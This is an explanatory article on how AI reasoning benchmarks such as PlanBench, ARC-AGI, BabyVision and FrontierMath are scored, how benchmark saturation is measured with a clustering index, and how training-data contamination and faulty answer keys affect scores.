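# Benchmark saturation in frontier AI models and the measurement of abstract reasoning, planning and visual pattern recognition

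## What is a reasoning benchmark and how is it scored?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. A reasoning benchmark is designed to measure how well a model works out answers from the information it is given, rather than how much it retains from training. Most of these models are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models. Many are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many are multimodal, meaning they take images or video as well as text.

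Frontier models did well on most written exams before 2025, but researchers usually named three exceptions: inferring an abstract rule from a few examples, planning a long sequence of actions, and recognising simple visual patterns. The planning exception became widely known through the annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). In *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), Stanford HAI wrote that models "excel at tasks like International Mathematical Olympiad problems" but still struggle with harder reasoning tests such as PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The praise for mathematics rested on a sudden improvement on a qualifying exam for the olympiad, where OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 74.4% and its GPT-4o had scored 9.3%, according to the survey's chapter *Technical Performance*.

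That claim was about the models of its time, and the part about planning is no longer true. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style planning tasks, while the strongest specialised planning program solved 234.

### One task, from prompt to score

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of how a benchmark is scored, because every step is visible. It uses problem types that planning researchers had long used in their competitions. The simplest is Blocksworld, in which coloured blocks stand on a table and one hand can move one block at a time. A block with another on top of it cannot be moved. In one item, the red block starts on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on top of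 the red one.

The model receives all this as a prompt in plain English. The prompt lists the four possible actions (pick up, put down, stack, unstack) and their restrictions, gives a solved example with a different arrangement, then presents the new problem and ends where the plan should begin. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, answered with six steps: take yellow off orange, put it down, take red off blue, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red.

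A small program then converted each line into a formal action, such as "(unstack yellow orange)", and a second program, the plan validator, checked whether the actions were legal in that order and reached the goal. The reference solution had only four steps, since the red block could have stayed where it was. GPT-4's plan still passed because the task required only a plan that works. PlanBench has a separate test that accepts only optimal plans, and it would have rejected this one because of the detour. If the first program cannot extract a plan from an answer, the answer counts as wrong, so the score depends partly on following the format.

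Each item is scored one if correct and zero if not, and accuracy is the average score. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34.3%, while InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, solved 41. Corrêa and colleagues report that these problems had at most five blocks and that their shortest solutions took at most sixteen steps. Their own tasks are far larger. The two sets of tasks are easy to confuse because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists results from the larger tasks under the heading "PlanBench".

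*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the terms engineers use for the parts of this procedure. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is whatever decides the result. The grader may be a program, another AI model or a person. Programs are fast and consistent, but they can reject a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. The Blocksworld validator avoids this problem because it tests whether a plan works instead of comparing it with a reference answer. Few subjects outside planning, mathematics and programming allow this kind of check.

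### A coloured grid and a tangled line

The best-known test of the ability to infer abstract rules is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). One of its items shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the first grid contains an unfinished symmetrical pattern and the second contains the same pattern completed. The solver must infer the rule from these three examples and use it to complete a fourth unfinished grid.

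Answers are graded by exact match. The solver chooses the size of the answer grid and fills each cell with one of ten colours, and a single wrong cell fails the task. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, so blind guessing scores close to zero.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual pattern recognition with 388 questions of a kind found in textbooks for children under twelve. One picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, with a winding line running from each to one of three coloured bins. The lines cross repeatedly, and the task is to match each item to its bin. The correct answer is blue for the cup, yellow for the newspaper and green for the core. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. In its written reasoning, the model followed the cup's line along the outside of the tangle to the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues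 attribute the error to switching lines at a crossing.

In BabyVision, another language model checks whether each answer means the same as the correct one. The answers are short, and the model's grades matched those of human graders in every case. Guessing is a bigger problem than in the grid puzzles, because about a third of the BabyVision questions are multiple choice, and the rubbish-sorting question has only six possible answers if each piece has its own bin.

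### Why recall was not supposed to help

A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, so a correct answer may be memorized. All three tests are designed to prevent this, but in different ways.

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. People wrote the ARC tasks by hand, each with its own rule. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, number and space that humans are thought to have from infancy. Chollet also left out language and other learned symbols. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) explains that a model therefore cannot succeed through "approximate retrieval", which means matching a question to something similar in its training text.

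PlanBench uses a random generator that can produce new problems not found on any web page. It also has an obfuscated version, which replaces the names of blocks and actions with random strings or misleading words but keeps the logic the same. A conventional planning program handles both versions identically, but a model that relies on the everyday meaning of "stack" and "table" should do worse on the obfuscated one.

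Chollet had considered generating ARC tasks automatically but mostly rejected the idea, because a developer could work out the generating program and so solve every task at once. The disagreement comes from two separate concerns, that a model has memorized the answers or that it has memorized a method. Random generation guards against the first but does little against the second, which is a real possibility with a problem as familiar as Blocksworld. Hand-written puzzles offer more protection against a memorized method, but they are slow to produce and can end up in training data once they are public.

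BabyVision appears to have the weakest defence because its pictures came from the web. However, annotators wrote new questions and answers, and excluded images that depended on reading text or on cultural knowledge. The main safeguard is that the benchmark tests things that are hard to put into words, such as the path of one line through a tangle, so general knowledge helps a model little.

None of this proves that a high score comes from reasoning. Chollet himself warned in 2019 that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

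### One attempt or several

Models usually give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a score depends on how many tries the rules allow. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on any one try. Engineers use two measures for *k* independent tries:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one try succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k, the chance that every try succeeds, which is *p*^*k*

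If a model has a 75% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in three tries (pass@3) is about 98%, and its chance of solving it all three times (pass^3) is about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good solution is enough and pass^k where customers expect the same quality every time. The two measures are equal for a single try.

Two models with the same average score on a single try can score differently when allowed more tries. If one model always solves the same half of a benchmark and never the other half, and another has an even chance on every task, both score 50% on average with one try per task. With three tries per task, where one success is enough, the first model stays at 50% and the second rises to 87.5% on average.

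The three benchmarks count attempts differently. PlanBench counts one answer per problem. ARC allowed three tries per test grid in 2019 and now allows two, which makes its scores a form of pass@2. BabyVision reports the average of three separate runs, which gives a steadier estimate of single-try accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 49.7% on BabyVision, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between runs, so a lead of a point or two on such a test means very little.

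### Compared with which humans?

A percentage score is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. This is usually a human baseline, the score of a defined group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. For BabyVision, 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The comparisons with children that gave the benchmark its name used only 20 questions. Twenty children in each of four age groups, all from one school population, had one 45-minute class period to answer them.

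ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles that followed in 2025, shows most clearly how much a comparison with humans depends on the definition of human level. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. A puzzle entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, so humans can solve 100% of them in the sense that someone in a small group can solve each one. Participants succeeded on 66% of the individual test grids they attempted, which is closer to the performance of a typical participant. A model that scores 80% is therefore below the human level if that level is set at 100%, but above it if it is set at 66%.

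Some baselines count actions instead of correct answers. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 edition, replaces the grids with small games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes it a somewhat demanding standard.

### Who gets to see the questions

Publishing a benchmark lets anyone check it, but its questions can then end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC competitions, therefore divides its tasks into a public set for practice, a semi-private set of 120 tasks and a private set of another 120 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The foundation does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, where they could leak. It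 sends the private tasks to no outside company and uses them for the competition's final scoring. Official top scores come only from the two unpublished sets.

ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the new edition has more private games than public ones, and the public games are there mainly to show people the format. The public games also have different mechanics from the private ones, so training on them should give less of an advantage. However, outsiders cannot inspect the private games behind a headline score.

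### The harness and the effort setting

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that presents the tasks, stores the history of the exchange and passes on the model's actions. The harness hardly matters for a single question with a single answer, but in a game of several hundred moves it determines how much of the history the model can still see when it chooses its next move.

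ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores under two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, a technique called compaction. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

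Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers or acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore shows a model as a series of connected points, one for each effort level. A score quoted without its harness and effort setting is hard to compare with other scores.

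### The succession of tests since 2019

The first ARC set lasted longest. The best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, but by September 2026 the set was nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026), meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Scores on its successors rose faster. The best model on ARC-AGI-2 scored 3% in May 2025, and by February 2026 the top score was 84.6%. Much the same happened to tests of academic knowledge and mathematics. Stanford HAI's 2025 survey already counted three older benchmarks as saturated: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (programming). It named Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath as replacements, on which the best systems scored 8.8% and 2% respectively. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had reached 38.3% by the next edition of the survey. In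 September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which was then six months old.

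## When is a benchmark saturated, and how many are?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". A benchmark has discriminative power if it separates models of different ability by more than chance variation. A high score alone does not make a benchmark saturated, because the leading models' scores must also be so close that chance could explain the differences, as well as near the highest level the test allows.

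If the leading models are bunched together well below that level, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated test may start separating models again when better models arrive, with no change to its questions. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC set as an example in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey describes several tests that look stagnated, covering tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Models scored between 60% and 90% on them, and as little as three percentage points separated the top 15.

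Scores can also bunch together because the models are about equally good. On the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, ratings have no upper limit that could cause bunching. But the top models of the four leading companies were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, while the top four had spanned about 97 points in the previous year's survey. Under the standard chess rating formula, voters would prefer the answer of a model with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time.

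### Why reaching human level does not settle it

A benchmark can still separate models that have passed human level, so reaching that level is not sufficient for saturation, although people often equate the two. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, models scoring 70% and 85% would both beat the 66% that members of the public scored, but the test would still separate them easily. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because many benchmarks have no reliable human baseline.

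A benchmark can also be saturated before models reach the human baseline. If the baseline is set at 100%, five models scoring 97% or 98% would all be below human level, but their scores would be too close to show which model is better.

### From three numbers to an index

Akhtar and colleagues measure the clustering with an index between 0 and 1. They calculate it from the number of questions *n*, the leaderboard's best score *s*₁ and its fifth-best score *s*₅. They used the top five models because most of the leaderboards they studied listed five to seven recent, capable models. Using fewer would make the estimate unstable, and using more would bring in outdated models.

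The calculation starts with the uncertainty of a single score. A model's score *s* on *n* questions estimates its success rate on questions of that kind. The typical error, called the standard error, is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.3 points with 10,000.

Akhtar and colleagues then replace the question count *n* with its square root, an effective size *m* = *n*^0.5, so 10,000 questions count as 100. They do this because the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would have almost no uncertainty and would hardly ever be classified as saturated.

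The next three steps compare the gap between the first and fifth models with its uncertainty:

- The standard error of the gap is SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*), because the squares of two independent errors add up.
- The normalised gap is *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, the number of standard errors between the two models.
- The saturation index is *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the first and fifth models have the same score, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an *S* of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" from 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below that.

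These labels do not match the conventional 95% test, which Akhtar and colleagues also describe. Under that test, two scores are statistically indistinguishable if *R* is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.02 or more. A benchmark can therefore have "low" saturation even though its leaders are tied under the 95% test. This is true of Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five models spanned 11.4 points, giving an *R* of 1.23 and an *S* of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues describe its discriminative power as strong.

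### How much depends on the exponent

Take a benchmark with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 89%. With the default exponent of 0.5, the effective size is 100. The standard error of the gap is √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.89 × 0.11/100), or 4.1 percentage points. The 3-point gap is then 0.72 standard errors, and *S* is 0.59, in the "moderate" range. Other exponents give very different results for the same scores:

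| Exponent | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 41.4 points | 0.07 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 (default) | 100 | 4.1 points | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.41 points | 7.2 | practically 0 |

So the same leaderboard is almost perfectly saturated or not saturated at all, depending on the exponent the researchers choose. With an exponent of 1, as in ordinary sampling theory, the best model's lead of 300 correct answers is far too large to be luck.

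Two arguments support a smaller exponent. First, the ordinary formula covers only the random selection of questions. It leaves out the effects of prompt wording and differences between harnesses, which do not average out as a test grows. Second, large sets tend to contain many similar questions, and the hundredth variant of a problem adds less information than the first. But neither argument justifies 0.5 in particular, which Akhtar and colleagues present as a trade-off between two extremes. Their formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, although both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question would usually give a smaller uncertainty.

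The researchers checked how much their choices matter by recomputing the index for all 60 benchmarks in their study. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two settings put the benchmarks in exactly the same order, and the share of benchmarks that keep the same label:

| Change of setting | Rank correlation | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
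| Exponent 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Exponent 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, but switching to an exponent of 1 changes the labels of 49 of the 60. Akhtar and colleagues note that most of these benchmarks move to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for judging whether a particular one is saturated.

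Setting the exponent to 1 does not fix the labels either. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That difference of five problems is within the range of chance under the 95% test. *S* is 0.92, or "very high", with the default exponent, but only 0.14, or "low", with an exponent of 1.

### Clustering at the top, in the middle and at zero

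The definition requires scores near the ceiling, but the formula has no term for how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues did not want to rely on a ceiling set from outside, so they use the best observed score instead. This puts the best model at the ceiling whatever its score. The index measures how closely scores cluster, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, even higher than that of MATH-500, yet its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues list its saturation as "very high" but explain in the accompanying text that this probably reflects stagnation.

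A more extreme case is *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The models had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Putting these results into the formula gives an *S* of about 0.78, which would count as "high" saturation. Because the index can be high even when nearly every attempt fails, anyone using it also has to look at the scores.

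### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues found an *S* of at least 0.7 for 29 of their 60 benchmarks (48%), and of at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29.

To choose the 60, they found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added others to cover gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. The sample fairly represents the text benchmarks that companies cite, but not benchmarks in general. The study left out every test that uses images or video, so its 48% figure doesn't cover visual pattern recognition.

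A higher exponent would lower *S* for every benchmark and shrink the count of 29, and a lower one would do the opposite. Some of the 29, probably including LiveBench, have stagnated rather than saturated. It is therefore safer to say that about half of the commonly cited text benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well than to say that about half are solved.

New benchmarks were not much less saturated than old ones. Of those released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were in the high or very high saturation range, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. If saturation mainly built up slowly over time, far fewer of the newest benchmarks should have been in that range.

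The leaderboards in the study mostly show models from 2025. Later models' scores are closer together on at least one of the tests, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. Its top five scores ranged from 82.9% to 87.7% in the study, and from 93.7% to 96.0% in a comparison that OpenAI published in September 2026. With the 564 questions that Akhtar and colleagues list for the test, *S* rises from 0.80 to 0.88. With a third as many questions, it would still rise, from 0.88 to 0.93.

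### How fast the scores rose

Four well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning show the pace of saturation: MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. They were meant to be progressively harder. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

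There is little evidence for recent MMLU scores because companies have less reason to publish them. OpenAI's September comparison covers dozens of tests but not MMLU. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) puts frontier models above 88%, but the article is not a careful source. It gives 46.9% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, although Anthropic had already reported 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Vellum, a software company that reproduced the figures.

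The starting score of about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch AI reported the intermediate scores, GPT-5 Pro's in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro's in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
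| MMLU | 2025 | at or above the human baseline | several | Stanford HAI |
| MMLU | November 2026 | above 88% | frontier models | Voss |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | GPT-4 | Akhtar and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 2025 | 87.7% | Grok 4 | Akhtar and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2026 | 96.0% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | by September 2026 | 60.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Vellum |
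| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | September 2026 | 65.0% | Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | before June 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | July 2025 | about 5% | best at launch | QbitAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | late 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | before June 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI |
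| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

Scores on GPQA rose from 38.8% to 96% in less than three years. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a much harder test, rose from 5% to nearly 98% in about 14 months. Anthropic released a newer model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September scores are no longer the latest.

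Part of the jump in FrontierMath scores comes from revisions to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. If none of those 19 could have been marked correct under the old answers, a perfect model would have scored only about 62% on the original set. The 38% and 97.6% scores are therefore not directly comparable. Models still improved, since GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 15 points more on the revised problems than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.0%.

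Another reason to look closely at these scores is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, along with their solutions. In Epoch AI's published results, however, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern.

Humanity's Last Exam has taken longer to approach saturation, and three Claude models now cluster between 63.6% and 65.0% on it with tools. Errors in the exam may account for some of the remaining 35%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports a review by physicists of the questions, reference answers and model responses in the exam's physics part. After they corrected wrong answers and repaired or excluded flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The second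 figure covers only the questions that the physicists kept, and other subjects may have fewer errors. But a test with many wrong reference answers has a ceiling well below 100%, so models that have reached it still appear to have much room for improvement.

Published scores for the same model can also differ. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with the 57.8% that Anthropic reported for the model without tools. The model refused to answer 9% of the questions in the independent tests, which may account for the difference.

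### One model at the ceiling

According to QbitAI, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Tier 4 was not yet saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition. The five models in OpenAI's comparison scored 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. With about 40 problems in the revised tier, these scores give an *S* of about 0.18, lower than the 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 data.

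Both judgments are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Epoch AI wants to track the most capable model, and a test that this model has almost completed cannot measure its successor's progress. A customer choosing among the five models could still learn something from the scores, though probably not for long, because the scores will no longer distinguish the models once the others catch up.

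### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well, saturation means that the models have mastered that ability. Akhtar and colleagues stress that this is progress and not a defect of the test. A model that solved every Blocksworld problem with up to five blocks would have saturated that part of PlanBench, and researchers could confirm the result by generating thousands of new problems. They would then have no reason to keep testing that skill, although they would have learned little about whether the model could solve problems with fifty blocks.

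When such a direct check isn't available, results on harder tests can take its place. A 99% score on MATH-500 would be weak evidence on its own because it might partly reflect memorization, and Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem with the benchmark. However, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on problems written for that year's contest, and later models solved nearly all of FrontierMath's unpublished research problems. Models that can do this are unlikely to have only memorized the easier material.

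In the opposite case, a test stops separating models before they have mastered its subject. This can happen because the test is too short to detect the remaining differences, or because the average score hides a specific weakness. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions require the model to notice a negation, and one model fails all 30 but gets everything else right. It scores 97%, the same as a model with 30 randomly scattered errors, but the first model is unsafe to use wherever a "not" matters.

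Akhtar and Reuel think saturation is most harmful when a benchmark has known faults, because people may conclude that a question about a capability is settled when it is still open. They see a particular risk in regulation that relies on fixed lists of benchmarks, since officials often cannot update the lists as fast as the benchmarks go out of date.

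## What besides ability can move a benchmark score?

A benchmark score can change for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Scores go up if the questions were in the model's training data or contain clues to their answers. Wrong reference answers usually push scores down. The makers' choice of questions can also lower the first scores, which makes later progress look faster than it was. A change of harness can also affect the score, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

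### How researchers detect contamination

Training data may contain a test question word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, or an online discussion of the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that these raise scores by different amounts, and that a model can memorize a question without answering it any better.

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for long passages that match the test. This misses training questions that have the same content as a test question but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried the filters that AI companies describe in their model reports on such pairs, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

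If the training data are secret, researchers can question a model to check whether it has seen a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this approach for 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real open-source software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, adapting its approach to their answers. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original programmers' fix or exact details of the task description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID.

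A third method compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should not assign a systematically higher probability to the published order. This test cannot detect questions that entered the training data one at a time or as paraphrases.

Estimates of how much of a benchmark is contaminated can vary widely with the method used. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) puts the contaminated share of MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, at 13.8% based on web searches and 72.5% based on probing the models themselves. Neither figure measures how many points contamination added to a score.

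### The rewritten arithmetic tests of 2024

Researchers can estimate the effect on scores by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether models do worse on them. Two groups did this in 2024 with GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8k, an existing benchmark, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by hired workers. The new problems resemble the old ones so closely that annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded only 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, but leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude did about equally well on both sets.

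The strong models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have learned arithmetic well enough not to need memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

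In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores fell across the 25 models they tested, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. In a separate test, adding one irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

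Later work has weakened that conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The original scores are based on 100 questions, so a difference of a few points can easily be chance. The generated versions also contained larger numbers on average, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant remarks.

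*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that stronger models mostly cope with changes in format and wording. They still did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say that there is no answer. This weakness is different from having memorized the test.

### How many points exposure adds

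The most direct way to measure the effect is to put test questions into the training data on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but were close to the maximum with about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the same models solved almost none of them. These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability, so they could solve few problems except by memorization.

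*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models on programming tasks with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not reveal. Singh trained two versions of each model and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Without the fact, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, and nearly all of the gain remained after Singh reworded the tasks. Rewording a test therefore does not always remove the effect of contamination. But a leaked fact would probably raise the score less for a model that could already work out many of the answers.

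Spiesberger and colleagues studied a less obvious problem, in which a model is trained on close equivalents of the test questions. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, including a 1% sample of the data from its first and largest training stage. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were such equivalents.

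The researchers then trained models on a mixture with the same proportion of rewritten questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions that the models had not seen in any form. In their experiments, scores on related tests mostly did not improve, which suggests that the models had learned to handle one type of question rather than to reason better in general. This evidence is limited because the related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. Spiesberger and colleagues also found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo 3's actual training data, so although the experiment shows that such exposure could raise scores, it does not show that this happened to Olmo 3's published score.

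For frontier models, much of the evidence on memorization comes from the companies that build them, since only they can search their own training data. Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had memorized solutions to problems in three versions of SWE-bench. It used another model to estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory, then removed every problem that any of the compared models might have memorized. This removed 8% to 15% of each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13 points before the removal.

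Anthropic also found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, were in its training data. It rewrote 100 of the questions to change the correct answers. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, so memorization probably hadn't helped much. Anthropic has an interest in defending its scores, but it left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because many of the images were in the training data and few of the questions could be rewritten at the same difficulty.

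### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Wrong reference answers lower the highest score a model can reach, as in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked a sample of MMLU questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors. If a perfect model were marked wrong on every flawed question, it would score about 93.5%.

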